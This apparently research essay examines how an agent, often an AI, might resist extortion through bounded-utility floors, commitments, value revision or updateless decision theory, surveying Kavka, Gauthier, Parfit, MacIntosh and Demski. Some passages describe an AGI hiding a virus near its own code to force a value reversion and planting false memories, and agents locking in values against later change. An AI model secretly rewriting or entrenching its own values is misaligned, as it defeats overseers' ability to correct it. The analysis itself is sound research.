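The target would have rejected a floor of 20 if it had considered it directly, but it reaches that floor in two steps that each look like improvements at the time. It ends up with an expected loss of 10 as measured by U, when it could have kept its original values and lost 7.

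The pressure that makes the target's floor unstable tightens the bound on its values and does not return it to U. If threats became easier to make, so that each cost 5 instead of 10, a floor of 20 would no longer deter them. The target would move to a floor of 10, giving up nothing that it still valued. If threats became harder to make again, the target would have no reason to restore the floor of 20, because by its new values a deeper floor would only lead it to buy insurance it doesn't want.

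A threatener might instead demand that the target remove its floor, and then extort it in the ordinary way. A target with a floor of 20 that foresaw this would refuse. Under V, refusing has an expected loss of 10, while complying would lead to a payment of almost 500, which V counts as a loss of 20.

### When the threats are gone

Suppose the accident risk recurs every year, and the target adopted a floor of 20 because it expected a threat 20% of the time. Threats then stop for good. By U, the target should remove the floor and start buying insurance again. By V, doing so would raise its expected loss from 0.2 to 2, so it keeps the floor and keeps declining insurance. Each year this leaves it 8 units worse off by U.

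In a year with a 20% chance of a threat, the floor saves 92 compared with having none. Twelve years without threats cancel this saving. A floor just over 200 would have done almost as well in the dangerous year, with an expected loss of 22 instead of 10, and would have been the better choice after two years without threats. (This ignores that each premium brings the target a little closer to its floor.) How shallow a floor the target should adopt therefore depends on how long the danger will last as well as how great it is now.

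### Letting earlier values veto a change

Miller and colleagues suggest a way to prevent an agent from sliding towards values it would originally have rejected. In their example of such a slide, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its values to give equal weight to both goods. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared values, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of all paperclips, so both agree. The former paperclip maximizer has consented to each change and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

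To prevent this, the paperclip maximizer should have included in its first change an enormous penalty for any later change that would be harmful by its original values. If it adds such a penalty with every change, it will make only changes that are acceptable under all its past utility functions.

In the example, this rule stops the target from moving to a floor of 20 when the chance of a threat is 1%, because the move is worse by U. It allows the move when that chance is above 8%, because the move is then better by U too. The rule also matters before the first change. Without it, a target that foresaw the slide would know that adopting a floor just over 200 meant ending up with a floor of 20, so it would keep U and lose 7 on average. With the rule, it could adopt the floor just over 200 and lose 3.

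The penalty is hard to fit into bounded values, since a V that never falls below −20 can't include a penalty that large. The target would have to exempt the penalty from the floor. A threatener that could tamper with the target's code might then threaten to trigger the penalty, so it should apply only to changes that the target makes voluntarily.

The rule doesn't help the target return to U after threats have stopped. A change must be acceptable under both its past and present values, and this one would be acceptable only under its past values. Miller and colleagues also mention a drawback for the original agent, which wants its successors to be free to do whatever best serves the original agent's values. It might therefore limit how far its successors can restrict later changes. But the easier an agent makes it to undo its new values, the less other agents will trust them.

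### Planning to change back

Judged by U, the ideal floor would disappear as soon as the danger had passed. But if the target announced a date on which it would return to U, a threatener could wait until then and demand almost 500. If the threatener thinks there is a probability r that the target will have returned to U by the time it must answer, the threatener gains about 500r − 10 on average, so the threat is profitable if r is more than 2%.

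The target could instead promise to return to U only when nobody can threaten it any more. Threateners would then have a reason to keep quiet until it returned. Giving a trusted third party the power to restore U has the same weakness, because threateners would have to be at least 98% sure that the third party wouldn't act too early to be deterred.

A secret return to the old values would preserve deterrence if nobody suspected it. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might hide a computer virus near its code to restore its old values after some time. The restoration would have to be involuntary, because by then the AGI would not want its old values back. In the example, returning to U is worse by at least 1.8 a year under V, so the target would delete the virus if it could find it easily.

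Miller and colleagues expect AGIs to spend resources guarding against their own past selves in this way. In the story that opens their paper, the AGI suspects that its earlier self planted both the virus and false memories. It briefly considers destroying itself to prevent the change, but decides the risk is too low to justify it. These precautions make a change of values less attractive.

### Bounded preferences in AI systems

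Recent work on AI systems concerns gains more than losses. Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy an AI system's unintended desires when this takes few resources, so that the system can concentrate on being helpful. The proposal depends on the desires continuing to take few resources to satisfy. The pink car example shows one way this could fail, since an AI with a simple goal can always want to be more certain of achieving it.

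Forethought recommends a bounded preference called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The proposed utility of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. An AI with these values would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. Forethought admits this seems unwise, but argues that the AI would have no reason to abandon these values. The AI maximizes expected utility, so its preferences have no inconsistencies that others could exploit to take its money.

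If an agent with CARA dislikes each of a set of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set. So a common argument against risk aversion, that an agent facing the same gamble many times should accept it every time because luck evens out, fails for this agent. The version of the argument about many copies facing similar choices fails for the same reason.

The hard floor in the running example fails this test. A target with a floor just over 200 would buy one year of insurance for 2. It would refuse a hundred-year policy for 200, because paying would certainly take it almost to the floor, while going without insurance leaves a 37% chance of losing nothing. If it plans for the long run, it will drop its insurance, even though it would buy each year's policy if it considered them separately. Forethought's function keeps the same attitude to risk as the number of decisions grows.

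But CARA bounds utility only from above, not from below. If the target had these values, with one unit worth a dollar, it would pay up to 930 to avoid a 50% chance of losing 1,000, compared with 500 under U. The AI would be easier to buy off and easier to extort. Forethought's case for stability also rests mainly on the absence of internal defects, so it doesn't rule out pressure from threateners that can see the AI's values. Forethought acknowledges that real systems could only approximate CARA, but doubts that this would lead them to revise their preferences, because doing so wouldn't remove their computational limits. The results of Tětek and colleagues are less reassuring, since the agent in their model drifts through imperfect choices without ever deciding that its values are defective.

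Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil CARA in four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They gave a frozen copy of each model a short first-person description of a risk-averse character, then trained each model to imitate its frozen copy on open-ended decisions in areas such as personal finance and incident response. They used menus of options with numerical probabilities only for testing.

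The trained Gemma models came close to matching the copies that were given the description, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best Qwen models chose CARA's recommended option 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the menus did so between 46% and 57% of the time. For the Gemma models, training on the menus worked at least as well, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

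This is evidence that a trained attitude to risk can carry over to unfamiliar questions, at least in some models. The models in these experiments could not modify themselves or choose successors, so the results do not show whether a model would keep that attitude if given the chance to change it.

As a side effect, the training increased the preference for immediate rewards in all four models. If this amounts to heavier discounting, it would speed up the deterioration that Tětek and colleagues describe. With γ at 0.9 instead of 0.99 and the same ε of 0.01, a self-modifying agent could lose everything by step 67 instead of step 918.

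## Can a resolve to refuse threats last if the values stay the same?

A target that keeps U and commits to refusing every extortion threat has no floor to maintain. It also keeps its insurance, so if threateners believe the commitment, it loses only the premium of 2. But if someone threatens it anyway and demands 400, refusing has an expected loss of 500 by U and paying has a loss of 400, so the target has a reason to break its commitment. A target with a floor of 20 has no such reason, because V counts refusing as a loss of 10 and paying as a loss of 20.

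Philosophers have argued about this difficulty since the 1970s, though mostly about threats an agent makes rather than threats it resists. Their standard example is nuclear deterrence.

### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If its rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argued that forming the intention is still right, even though carrying it out would be wrong, because the intention will very probably prevent the attack.

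This contradicts the principle, which philosophers rarely bother to state, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka argues that an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to, but that a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place.

He then argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention at all. An agent who did not treat conclusive moral reasons as conclusive would not be moral, and one who did but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational. A rational and good agent could grit his teeth and pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thought that this would only amount to trying to form the intention. He described such an agent as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue."

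Kavka wrote about right and wrong, but the puzzle also has a version that concerns only rationality. The philosopher MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes it using an agent that wants nothing except to minimize harm. Three plausible claims then conflict:

1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it has the highest expected utility.
2. It is irrational to retaliate once deterrence has failed, because that only adds to the harm.
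3. It is irrational to intend to do something irrational.

The first claim implies that the intention to retaliate is rational, and the other two imply that it is not. The same conflict arises for a target who intends to refuse to pay. David Gauthier, who started much of the later debate, at first rejected the second claim and later the first. David Lewis and Derek Parfit rejected the third. MacIntosh tries to keep all three by letting the agent's aims change.

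### Gauthier's two answers

Under Gauthier's first theory, from 1984, an intention is rational if forming it has the highest expected utility, and an act is rational if it carries out a rational intention. The target's refusal would be rational even at an expected loss of 500, because committing to refuse was the best choice beforehand.

One of his arguments was that the intention deters the enemy only if a rational agent would act on it, so acting on it must be rational. MacIntosh replies that this looks like arguing that something is true because it would be useful if it were. Even if an intention must be able to cause the retaliation to deter, the retaliation need not be rational.

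Gauthier gave up this theory in 1994. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013) explains that Gauthier had come to think it irrational to carry out a threat if doing so would leave one worse off than never having made it. On his new theory, an agent should form an intention only if it expects to be better off, even after acting on the intention, than if it had never formed it.

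Promises can pass this test. Suppose two people would both gain by cooperating, and one will go first if she can see that the other will reciprocate. When his turn comes, he could gain more by cheating, but even if he keeps his word, he does better than if she had not trusted him. Someone who retaliates after a nuclear attack does worse than if he had never threatened to, so the theory allows the promise and rules out the threat.

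It also rules out some promises. Suppose the other person offers only an 80% chance that she will cooperate first, and only if he guarantees that he will cooperate second. One time in five, he will have to cooperate knowing that she has cheated him, and will end up worse off than if he had promised nothing. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier accepted this result.

By this test, a commitment to refuse extortion counts as a threat, even though the target threatens nobody. If someone demands 400 anyway, the committed target expects to lose 500, whereas without the commitment it would have paid 400. The commitment leaves it 100 worse off, so on the 1994 theory the target should not have made it.

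Gauthier's later theory seems too strict. By U, the commitment is worth making if it deters more than one in five of the threateners who would otherwise demand 400, but the theory calls it irrational if there is any chance that the target will have to act on it. MacIntosh makes a similar criticism about deterrence. The later theory protects an agent from a very unlikely disaster by exposing it to an almost certain one.

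### The coconut and the robber

Parfit had objected to the earlier theory with a case about resisting threats. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he describes two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always does what he threatens. He plans to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, which she manages to do.

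Then, by bad luck, the man with the bomb has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, so on Gauthier's first theory keeping the coconut is rational, even though she knows they will both die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.

He later said that an agent need not keep a disposition that has not made its life go better. Parfit then changed the case so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the woman's life. Her disposition has done her more good than harm overall, even if it kills her now, so on the revised theory she should still keep the coconut. In case someone objects that death is no worse than slavery, Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut.

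Gauthier would have to agree that she should now lose her disposition if she can. Parfit argues that if it is irrational for her to keep the disposition, having it cannot make acting on it rational.

Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still beneficial. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but Parfit points out that it would undermine Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but it may no longer help them when the time comes to keep the agreement. A commitment to refuse threats similarly helps the target only until a threatener has decided whether to make a threat.

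Parfit's other case comes from Schelling. A robber tells a man that he will start killing the man's children unless he opens his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. The robber can see that threats are now pointless and that the man cannot call the police, so he is less likely to kill anyone.

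While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational, since they show the robber that threats won't work. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they result from a disposition that it was in the man's interests to acquire. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

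Adopting a floor is something like taking the drug. The target changes itself to make threats pointless, and the change has side effects that are bad by its original values. One of these is turning down insurance, which corresponds to burning the manuscripts. The analogy is imperfect, because a target with a floor still reasons well about what it wants.

### Whether a policy can justify its acts

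Lewis had reached a similar conclusion about deterrence in 1984, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that it would be rational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that a person cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

Parfit replies that the policy does not require the acts. The intention deters the enemy, and the retaliation is an unwelcome side effect of having it. People can accept a policy without thinking that its side effects are good. This seems right about the target too. Its commitment to refuse protects it because threateners can see the commitment, while an actual refusal protects it only if someone else is watching.

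Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality will do better than people who don't. Parfit thinks this shows at most that the belief is useful. A demon might reward people for believing that their acts are rational only if they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false. Gauthier's original argument started from the ordinary theory that rational acts are those expected to be best for oneself. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if this theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the theory is false, it doesn't matter that believing Gauthier's view would be rational according to it.

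### The reversion problem

Parfit objects that acting on Gauthier's dispositions may be irrational. MacIntosh argues that a rational agent would not even keep them. The example from the start of this section shows why. Before anyone threatens the target, the best disposition by U is to refuse, but once the threatener has made its demand, the best is to pay. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition it is best to have, the target should have become someone who refuses, and should now become someone who pays.

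MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Mark Vorobej had made much the same argument about deterrence in 1986. Gauthier answered that a rational agent does not recalculate at every moment, because it is better off being the kind of agent that stands by its dispositions. MacIntosh replies that this also changes with time, since after the attack the agent is better off being the kind that reconsiders.

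On his account, the problem arises because the agent's desires stay the same. The agent still evaluates its intentions by those desires, so when its circumstances change, the intention it should have changes too. He argues that Gauthier's later theory has the same problem with promises, because once the other person has cooperated, the agent would do better with an intention to cheat.

Other agents can foresee this. A threatener that expects the target to revert ignores the commitment, demands 400 and makes a profit of 390. As with a floor that might be fake, the threat is worth making unless the threatener is at least 98% sure that the target will hold out.

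The target could try to make itself unable to abandon its resolve. MacIntosh (1991) considers dispositions that work like a doomsday machine inside the agent's head, causing it to retaliate whatever it wants at the time. He agrees that it could be rational to acquire such a mechanism but doubts that the agent would then be retaliating freely and rationally. This is a problem for Gauthier, who wanted the retaliation itself to be rational, but it should not trouble a target that only wants threateners to leave it alone.

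A more practical problem is that a target that can rewrite itself will want to remove the mechanism when a threat arrives. Suppose the target loses L units by removing it. It will then remove the mechanism and pay any demand d for which d + L is less than 500. The threatener profits only if d is above 10, so the mechanism deters it only if L is at least 490. Against a threatener that can destroy 1,000,000 units, L would have to be at least 499,990. A floor of 20 needs no such penalty, because the target prefers to refuse according to V.

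### Changing the aim

MacIntosh's remedy is for the agent to change what it wants. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) begins with an agent that wants as little harm as possible. The agent best serves this aim by coming to want retaliation after an attack by someone it could have deterred, and as little harm as possible otherwise. The enemy can see this and probably does not attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the agent now wants most to retaliate, so retaliating is rational by ordinary standards.

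The agent does not revert, because reverting would stop it from retaliating. It adopted the new preference to prevent harm, but it now values retaliation for its own sake, so the preference does not lapse when it stops being useful. By contrast, someone who wants a key only to open a door stops wanting it once the door is open.

MacIntosh also says that the agent should change as little as possible, and he illustrates this with Kavka's 1983 puzzle. Someone will pay you a million dollars tonight if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a while. You get the money even if you never drink the toxin. MacIntosh thinks you should come to want to drink this particular glass of toxin while remaining just as averse to all other nausea. You then form the intention, collect the money and drink.

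Of Macintosh's cases, the one closest to adopting a bound appears in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993). One person has many marbles, and another has none and wants as many as possible. The owner is tired of guarding his marbles, so he offers her five if she comes to want exactly five and would pass up chances to steal more. If she declines, she gets none. She can best satisfy her wish for as many marbles as possible by replacing it with a wish for exactly five. Her bound limits gains, and she adopts it to get a deal rather than to escape a threat. But she accepts it because another agent can see what she wants, which is also why the target accepts a floor.

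In a harsher version, she can have the five marbles only if she comes to hate marbles, and the owner will then force them on her. Macintosh thinks she should still change. She will be unhappy with the result, but she wants marbles when she chooses, and changing gets her more of them. The realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues also judge a change by their present values.

People may be unable to change their desires so easily. MacIntosh believes that a fully rational person's desires would change automatically once the person saw the advantage of changing them, as beliefs change in response to evidence. He allows that others might need a pill, a hypnotist or a different set of friends, and that they should weigh the drawbacks of these methods when deciding whether to change. This is a serious doubt about people, but it doesn't apply to the target because we assume the target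 can rewrite its own values.

### Is this bad faith?

Many philosophers would say the agent is deceiving itself, since it values retaliation only because doing so is advantageous. According to MacIntosh (1992), Kavka called such a change in preferences a corruption. Even if the agent's acts fitted its new preferences, they would be irrational by its old ones.

MacIntosh replies, in part, that preferences differ from beliefs. Someone who made himself believe a falsehood for money would be irrational, because beliefs should follow the evidence. Basic preferences have no similar standard, at least for those who agree with David Hume that reason cannot determine what people should fundamentally want. If the old preferences are the only standard, changing them does not seem to violate them, since they are the reason for the change.

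MacIntosh has a different argument against those who think that some aims are objectively correct. Suppose a theory requires people always to act so as to advance some good X, and never to intend to act against X. Now suppose the only way to protect X is to take a pill that will make you intend to act against X in some unlikely situation. The theory requires you to take the pill, because that protects X. MacIntosh says it also forbids you to take it, because you would end up with a forbidden intention. He concludes from this contradiction that there is no aim a rational person must always keep.

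The argument needs the step from "never have this intention" to "never do anything that would give you this intention". Parfit would reject that step. In his view it is rational for the robbed man to take the drug and irrational for him to burn his manuscripts afterwards. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts. Someone who judges only acts, and treats bad intentions as one of their effects, does not contradict himself about the pill. So MacIntosh has not shown that every aim must be open to revision, though his reply to those who agree with Hume still stands.

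For the target, the charge of bad faith depends on what U is. If U only describes what the target happens to want, replacing it does no wrong. If U is supposed to record what really matters, as with Armstrong's friendly AI, people below the floor matter as much after the change as before. The AI may still be right to adopt the floor, but afterwards it will be mistaken about how much those people matter.

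### From making threats to refusing them

MacIntosh's main example, nuclear deterrence, involves making a threat rather than refusing one, but much of his argument carries over. A commitment to refuse works by influencing someone else's choice in advance, and if it fails, acting on it is worse than giving in. These two features are enough to create the reversion problem. The moral side of Kavka's paradox is less troubling here, because someone who refuses to pay does not kill anyone, although the threatener may.

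But nuclear retaliation in these examples is the last thing that happens, so nobody is left to learn from it. An extortionist, by contrast, may come back, and others may be watching. In the running example, the target's expected loss is 100 greater if it refuses a demand for 400 than if it pays. If paying would bring another demand for 400 that refusing would prevent, refusing is better according to U whenever the chance of that second demand is above 25%. A target that often faces threats in public can therefore keep both its values and its resolve. Its resolve is weakest when a threat is secret or clearly the last one.

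The other difference concerns threateners that no commitment could have deterred. MacIntosh does not want the agent to retaliate pointlessly when an attack was already certain before it changed its preferences, so he has it want to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate made less likely to attack. He stipulates that the enemy cannot choose whether it is deterrable, but an extortionist often can. It could avoid learning the target's values, or commit to the threat before learning them. If the target paid everyone it could not have deterred, extortionists would have a reason to make themselves impossible to deter.

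The target would therefore need to want to refuse them as well. MacIntosh's reasoning can support this broader preference, but only because having it makes extortionists less likely to bind themselves. The target has to consider how its values affect extortionists before they bind themselves, and not just whether those values deter the one it now faces.

### A floor or a dislike of giving in

If MacIntosh is right, a target that reconsiders its choices by U cannot rely on a bare resolve to refuse a single, final threat, and should change its values instead. But his argument does not support a floor, because he wants the smallest change that would work, and a floor of 20 changes how the target treats accidents as well as threats. A smaller change would be for the target to dislike giving in to extortion in itself, while still counting every accident in full.

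This is close to the penalty Miller and colleagues suggested, and it too would have to grow with the threatened harm. The floor is the better change only if the target cannot reliably tell extortion from trade and accidents.

MacIntosh's remedy also does not make the new values permanent, since he says that the agent should change them again if that would best serve them. A target with a floor just over 200 would therefore be following his recommendation if it moved to a floor of 20 because by V it has almost nothing to lose. His argument rules out a return to U but not further moves away from it.

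On Gauthier's first theory, a target that rationally committed itself to refusing threats is rational to refuse them, so its values don't need to change. In 1988 he insisted that his proposal differed from one about revising preferences and worked on its own. To defend it, he would need an answer to the reversion problem, such as a reason why an agent should judge its acts only by the plan it once made. Agents that choose whole policies in advance follow a rule of this kind. On his later theory, the target should not commit itself to refusing.

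Lewis rejected the idea that a rational agent would come to prefer retaliation. He could still advise the target to commit itself to refusing, though he would say that actually refusing was irrational. Parfit could agree, and could add that wanting something different does not change what is good for a person. If the woman on the island had come to want to keep her coconut more than to live, blowing herself up on the day of her rescue would still be terrible for her. But neither objection counts against making the change, and the man should take the drug whatever one says about the manuscripts.

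So the dispute over whether refusing would be rational affects what the target does only if it cannot bring itself to do what it judges to be irrational. Parfit doubts that people in general have this limit, though he accepts that some would need drugs or hypnosis to overcome it. A target that always takes the option with the highest expected U has this limit by definition. If nobody else will ever learn of its answer, that target pays the 400, unless it has already changed its values or installed a lock that would cost it more than 100 to remove.

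## Does an agent that chooses whole policies need to change its values?

A target that always takes the act with the highest expected U pays when it can do so in secret, because it considers only what its answer will change after the demand arrives. But a threatener that chose its target by predicting the answer has already reacted to what the target would do. Some decision theorists therefore think that an agent should choose a whole policy, meaning a response to every situation it might face, and then follow it. Such an agent might refuse threats without changing its values.

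### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict exactly how it will respond to a demand. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the system will stop it. The researcher dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the system will pay.

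An agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, chooses by comparing what its possible acts would cause. Once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million, so such a system pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would have left the system alone if it had been certain to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has a program that will publish information incriminating her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal reasoner pays, and so does a follower of evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Yet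 before the blackmail, either would pay for a way to force itself to refuse.

An agent that follows functional decision theory does not need to change its values. The theory tells the agent to treat its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and to pick the output that leads to the best results, counting everything the output affects. The blackmailer predicted the agent's choice by working out what the same procedure would do. So when the agent imagines refusing, it also imagines that she predicted a refusal and never ran the program. That outcome is better than losing $1,000, so the agent refuses, and a competent blackmailer leaves it alone.

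The agent does not have to believe that its refusal affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal reasoners make the stranger assumption, since they imagine their act changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent gives the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain the theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025) with an example of Vladimir Nesov's. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth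 $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. The same reasoning makes it refuse the blackmailer. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe functional decision theory as a generalization of Dai's theory.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. A functional agent therefore refuses even with the blackmail letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, which is probably a slip for 0.11%.)

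In the running example, let e be the chance that the threatener mistakes a target that would refuse for one that would pay. When the demand is 400, refusing loses 500e on average, so the target refuses if e is below 80%. If the threatener can destroy 1,000,000 units, refusing loses 500,000e, so the target refuses only if e is below 0.08%. Choosing policies therefore does not fully protect an agent with unbounded values, because a threatener can make up for poor predictions with a larger threat. A floor would make the target refuse, but unless it also deterred the threatener, refusing would be worse than paying, as measured by U.

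### Is it rational to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. The functional decision theorist replies that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this victim already has been, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

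Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who follow causal decision theory do far better than functional agents. Functional agents do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands, and he agrees that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account. But the engineer would also have to consider whether anyone was punishing functional agents for their decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win in such a world, and claim only that theirs does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on why.

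Schwarz also objects that the theory is unfinished. To use it, the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one, and he knows of no good account of how to assign probabilities under an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this problem open.

Schwarz suggests changing the agent's values instead. A victim proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse the blackmailer, and refusing is then the rational choice under causal decision theory. This is close to MacIntosh's remedy, which is to come to want retaliation for its own sake. Schwarz and the functional decision theorists can therefore agree that an agent is better off being someone who refuses, while disagreeing about whether it should change its values or its rule for choosing.

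Academic philosophers have mostly sided with Schwarz. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill writes that many people in the rationality community take the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists do not. In his best-known example, you must choose between two open boxes, one of which contains a live bomb. You can take the other box for a small fee. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would avoid that box. Functional decision theory tells you to take the box with the bomb, since people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. Refusing a threat that someone has already made is a milder case of accepting a bad outcome because people willing to accept it rarely face it.

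Some people who like the recommendations of functional and updateless theories see them as theories of commitment that answer a different question from causal decision theory and do not compete with it. Nearly everyone agrees that the target should bind itself to refuse, if it can, before anyone has threatened it. It could also make a general resolution to act, in every situation, as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Functional and updateless theories would then describe what this resolution requires, and causal decision theory would describe the best act for someone who had not made it. In a 2026 research agenda on bargaining between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk similarly counts a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

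This view makes the dispute less puzzling but leaves some differences. An agent that starts out as a causal reasoner must still make its resolution last, which is the reversion problem again, although an AI system might do so by rewriting its decision rule. The agent would also make the resolution only because of the effects of making it. If the researcher in the stock market example copied the system's code last year, nothing the system resolves today can change his prediction. A causal reasoner would therefore resolve to refuse everyone except him, whereas a system that had followed functional decision theory from the start would refuse him too.

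### Why an updateless agent need not rewrite itself

If refusing is already the agent's best policy, it should not need to change itself in order to refuse. Demski and colleagues prove a version of this for UDT 1.1, a form of updateless decision theory. Their agent has beliefs from before it observes anything. It considers every policy π, which assigns an act to each possible observation, and adopts the one with the highest E[u | my policy is π].

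Some acts are self-modifications, which change how the agent will respond to other observations. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent could always fake such an act. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference. Under their Policy Fairness assumption, a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour, meaning what the agent ends up doing, whether or not it modifies itself along the way.

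The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take any policy that includes a self-modification.
2. Replace the self-modification with its fake version, and write the responses it would have produced directly into the policy. Repeat this until no self-modifications are left.
3. The new policy has the same effective behaviour as the old one, so by Policy Fairness it has the same expected utility.
4. Every policy with a self-modification is therefore matched by an equally good policy without one, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

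Suppose the target considers rewriting its code on Monday so that it will refuse a demand on Tuesday. An updateless target could instead pretend to rewrite its code and refuse on Tuesday anyway, because it chooses both days' acts together. A causal reasoner that only pretended would choose again on Tuesday and pay.

The theorem allows ties, so in the terms used earlier it shows that the agent is reflectively consistent, not that it is reflectively stable. It also compares expected utilities, so it does not apply to an agent with unbounded values whose expected utilities do not exist.

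Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe this one as "not very satisfying". The agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself to choose well. But nobody could build a powerful agent that worked out its response to every possible observation in advance. Demski and colleagues want a proof that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

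An earlier form of the theory, UDT 1.0, comes closer to needing a change because it chooses one response at a time and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too. An agent using UDT 1.0 could gain by changing itself into one that chooses its whole policy.

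Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 also never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has no such coordination problems, but they consider that assumption bold and unjustifiable. Another version of the proof makes weaker assumptions about coordination, but allows each self-modification to change only one response. It also requires the agent to know how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

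A real agent also has limited time to think. Its earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary, so a policy that looked best under those beliefs may be bad. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to, but they do not yet know how to specify this.

### From rewriting code to changing values

Demski and colleagues do not discuss extortion or changes of values, but their theorem suggests something about both. Replacing U with V is a self-modification that affects the world through what the agent then does. If other agents respond only to that behaviour, an updateless agent can get every benefit of V by keeping U and behaving as V would have made it behave. It can also do better, because it does not have to buy insurance the way an agent with a floor would, so it can refuse extortionists and still protect itself from accidents.

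The inference fails if threateners respond to the values themselves. A threatener might have a scanner that reads only utility functions. It assumes that everyone is a causal reasoner, so it threatens any target for whom half the counted harm exceeds a demand of 400. It therefore threatens a target that keeps U every time, even if that target always refuses. If such a threatener appears 20% of the time, refusing has an expected loss of 102 with insurance, and paying has an expected loss of 82. A target with a floor of 20 has an expected loss of only 10, because the scanner shows that threatening it is pointless.

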